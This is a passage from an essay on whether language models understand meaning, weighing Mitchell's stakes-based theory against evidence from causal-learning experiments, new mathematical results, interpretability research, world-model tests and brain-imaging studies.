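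Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with all the sentences of English but quite different meanings. They argue that a model trained on it would be the same as one trained on English, so models are not sensitive to meaning. But people who used "hot" for cold things would be unlikely to write that hot stoves burn. To keep the text unchanged, many other words would have to change their meanings to match, and it is far from clear that any community living in this world could talk that way.

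This dispute is mostly independent of Mitchell's theory. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker has an intention if a thought with a certain content explains what the speaker says, whether or not the speaker has anything to gain or lose. An engineer might therefore build a machine that meets their condition but not Mitchell's, whereas the reverse is true of a bacterium.

The replies about reference also mostly fail to address Mitchell's argument. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a chatbot's "hot" refers to hot things. The word "hot" on a boiler's warning label does too, and nobody thinks the label understands it. Mitchell could accept that the chatbot's words refer to things and still deny that heat means anything to the chatbot.

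Søgaard's argument from structure comes closer. He uses a condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which a system can exploit a match between its internal states and the world only if the things they match are "of significance to" the system. Søgaard thinks that language models meet this condition, because their success depends on making correct inferences about those things. Mitchell would have to answer that succeeding at a task does not by itself make those things significant to the system. Søgaard is impatient with extra conditions of this sort, and asks what the "extra baggage" adds. It seems to add very little to an explanation of reference, since the robot's reading of 60 °C is about the pan whether or not the robot has anything to lose. Having something to lose would do more to explain why a wrong reading is a mistake by the robot's own standard and not just by its owner's.

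## Do the abilities and inner workings of language models show understanding?

Mitchell makes two testable claims in his 2023 epilogue, that a system cannot learn cause and effect by passively receiving data and that language models fail in situations their training data did not cover.

### Seeing a low needle and forcing one

Suppose the air pressure is low on 20% of days, and a barometer's needle tracks it perfectly. Storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and on 5% of other days. Anyone who sees a low needle should therefore expect a storm with a probability of 80%. Now suppose a prankster pins the needle at "low" every day. The pressure carries on as before, so the chance of a storm on any given day is:

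P(storm | needle forced low) = 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20

Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change how often storms occur, because the needle doesn't cause them. Someone who had recorded only the needle and the storms could not have predicted this, since the records would look the same if a low needle did cause storms. They could find out by moving the needle and checking whether the rate of storms changed.

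Mitchell calls intervening "the only way to really know" that a relation is causal, which is slightly too strong. If the needle jammed by accident for a month, it could provide the same evidence as if the prankster had pinned it. More importantly for language models, a weather diary might mention that someone pinned the needle through June and that storms came no more often than usual. A reader of the diary learns the result of an intervention without touching the barometer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make the same point about scientific papers, whose experimental data still come from interventions even if the reader didn't collect them.

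Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to run new experiments just from records of old ones. They trained a small agent to imitate recordings of an expert working with five linked variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. The links differed between recordings, but D never affected E. In the test, the agent faced new systems in which D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, used the new link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices were also closer to the optimal strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

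The same team tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They gave it a game in which colour, shape or texture determines which object wins a reward, and the player can alter objects to find out which property matters. The prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the three properties mattered. Chinchilla then succeeded at games that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

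These problems were small and tidy, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies. Their agent also had to intervene during the test because observing was not enough. So Mitchell was right that discovering a new causal relation usually takes an experiment, but wrong if he meant that a system has to learn how to experiment by experimenting.

Language-model agents now routinely run simple experiments. An agent looking for a bug can remove a line of code, run the program again and check whether the error has gone. This is Mitchell's own method of preventing X to see if Y still happens. He accepted that software acting in a simulated environment could count, so these agents meet part of his condition. They meet less of it if the learning has to last, because what an agent learns during a task usually stays in its notes and does not change the model's weights.

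### Problems that nobody had solved

Mitchell's claim about novelty has held up less well. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. This saves only about 1% for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The model cannot have copied the proof from its training data, because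 no one had proved the result before.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more ordinary work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

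A sceptic could say that the proof recombines known techniques and that the projects resemble others in the training data. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a version of this view, on which models succeed by interpolating, or filling in gaps between training examples. But human mathematicians also recombine known techniques. If interpolation includes refuting an assumption that specialists had relied on, then being restricted to interpolation isn't much of a limit.

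Mitchell, though, wrote about new situations "that humans can handle quite easily", and very few humans can handle 3SUM easily. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail on variations of the old question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. This is an odd combination of abilities, and it is fair to say that such a model's understanding is not the human kind. Neither result addresses Mitchell's point that animals manage with far less data and energy.

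### What researchers find inside

Test results alone don't show how a model gets its answers. A student can pass an exam by memorising last year's paper, or fail it because of a headache. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look at the computations inside a network and alter them to see what happens.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this research to argue for three tiers of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected.

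On the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity, or "feature", in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge whether it was named, described as "the colored bridge in SF", mentioned in another language or shown in a photograph. The feature reached its strongest activity only for this bridge, so it did not just represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

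The second tier is state-of-the-world understanding, or keeping track of facts, including facts that change. The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The board is hard to track because a single move can flip many discs to the other colour. Researchers trained a simple classifier for each of the 64 squares to read the square's state from the network's activity. The classifiers worked poorly when they looked for "black" and "white", but almost perfectly when they looked for "mine" and "yours". When researchers then changed the network's internal record of a disc, the network proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

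Principled understanding, the highest tier, means replacing many separate facts with a rule that covers them. In clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2, a network could store every sum separately or learn a procedure that also works for sums it wasn't trained on. In some training runs, networks appear to only memorise for a long time, then suddenly start getting unseen cases right. Researchers call this grokking. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall at that point, as one would expect if a compact rule had replaced a long list.

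Othello-GPT is strong evidence that passive learners can pick up more than surface patterns. But Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that it is a small network in a closed world with fixed rules, and note that it seems to rely less on its internal board towards the end of a game, when shortcuts become easier. Millière and Buckner cite further work suggesting that it uses a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, instead of one consistent method. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the same model can contain both kinds of mechanism, so people should ask which one is performing a particular task.

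### Good directions from a bad map

The strongest evidence for Mitchell's view comes from networks that predict very well but lack a coherent model of what they predict. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips.

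To test whether the networks had learned a map, the researchers compared different routes to the same place. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are heading for the same hotel, they can take the same routes from there. A network with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations for both. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of a possible 1. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the directions from another network, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

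This mattered when the researchers introduced detours by replacing some of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones. The network completed 99% of trips without detours, 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns, and only 8% when they replaced 10%. A third network, trained on random wandering through the city, still completed 74% of trips when they replaced three quarters of its turns. It too had learned passively, but from records that covered far more of the odd situations a driver can get into. Its map was still incoherent, and it scored only 0.50 on the test with two taxis.

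Vafa and colleagues count a network as "allowing" a turn if it gives that turn a probability of at least 1%, and the exact scores depend on this threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that does not need one. The failures on detours don't depend on the threshold, though. People's mental maps of cities are often distorted too, but most drivers can find their way around a closed street.

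Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test on planets. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Then they trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is:

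F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers fitted a different and nonsensical formula for each batch of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

This closely resembles Mitchell's description of a system that can predict that Y follows X without knowing why. It also sets a high standard for understanding. Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry without ever finding the law of gravitation, but few people would say he understood nothing about planets.

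It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, since the taxi and planet networks were trained only on directions or coordinates. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that had enough clues to settle who sat where. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21. In the 2025 paper, three reasoning models made mostly poor predictions of planetary forces from ten examples per solar system, although they had not been told that the numbers were forces. All of these models are now old. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa also gives an example that suggests some understanding. When asked how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that the marble balances on top, language models get the order right, even though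 that question was presumably not in their training data.

### Who did what to whom

Another approach compares models with people's brains. For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people while they read 108 sentences. Many used nearly the same words but differed in who did what, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

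For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and how similar the sentences were according to several computer models. They then checked whether the pairs that ranked as more similar in the brain also ranked as more similar in the models. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings matched perfectly, and a negative correlation means that they tended to run in opposite directions. The researchers also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the results for the 918 pairs that shared many words.

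| Measure of similarity | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers, the kind of network behind language models | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word meanings for each role, such as doer and receiver | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4's own ratings | not reported | 0.838 |

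The transformers matched brain activity better than a method that ignores word order, but worse than the two methods that explicitly represent who did what. However, all the correlations with brain activity were small, and the correlation for people's own ratings of the sentences was almost exactly zero. A poor match with the scans therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to understand a sentence, because the people who rated the sentences understood them.

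The last row is the hardest to use against language models, because GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's better than any other method did. The method that best matched the brain also relied on GPT-4 to label who did what in each sentence. Fodor and colleagues say that transformers may well represent these roles, but conclude that transformers do not combine them with word meanings in the way the brain does. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) lists the networks in the transformer row as ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings. These systems turn text into lists of numbers and are not chatbots.

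Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found a similar split inside four small or older models. Overall, the models' internal states for "the lawyer saved the author" were closer to those for "the author saved the lawyer" than to those for "the author was saved by the lawyer". Some of their attention heads, the components that move information between words, reliably distinguished who had acted on whom, but this information had little influence on the overall representation. Both studies fit Mitchell's cautious statement that any understanding in these models does not seem to be the human kind, though neither shows that the models have no understanding.

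### If it works, is it understanding?

Functionalists hold that understanding depends on what a system does with information, not on what it is made of or whether anything matters to it. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that statistics do amount to understanding in any falsifiable sense. On this view, if a model can explain a proof, apply it to a new case and spot the flaw in a bad version, it makes no sense to say that it might not understand the proof.

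The writer Robert Wright considers how a system processes information as well as the results. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he proposes that a system understands if it uses information-processing structures that work like the ones human brains use to understand. He thinks language models have "key elements" of this, but not all of them. For example, they place words along thousands of dimensions of meaning, so "tiger" and "rattlesnake" might both score high for deadliness but differ in speed. Because his definition refers to inner workings, evidence from brain scans and interpretability research could count against the claim that a model understands, even if the model passed every exam. The Golden Gate Bridge feature supports Wright's case, while the incoherent map of Manhattan counts against it, at least for that network.

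Mitchell could accept all of this evidence and reply that competence does not show that anything matters to the model. This reply follows from his theory, though he has not explicitly made it to Wright or Agüera y Arcas.

In 2023 Mitchell treated failures on new problems as a sign that models lacked humanlike understanding. If those failures are evidence against understanding, then successes on new problems must be evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely to understand a subject as not, and expects it to solve a new problem 90% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A failure should lower their confidence that it understands from 50% to 12.5%, and a success should raise it to 75%.

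Mitchell could avoid this by saying that neither failures nor successes bear on whether things have meaning for a system. Wright complains that people who define understanding in terms of consciousness make their argument "impervious to counterargument", since nobody can check whether a computer is conscious. This complaint applies less to Mitchell, because people can check whether a system has to work to keep existing. No answer from a chatbot would count against his theory, but facts about how engineers built the chatbot might.

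It would still be odd to call the missing ingredient "understanding". People usually use that word to distinguish students who can follow Euclid's proof from students who can't, and all of them have something at stake in life. Mitchell could make a stronger case that stakes matter by predicting something that systems without a stake will be unable to do, however much their developers train them. That prediction would be useful, but a future model might prove it wrong.
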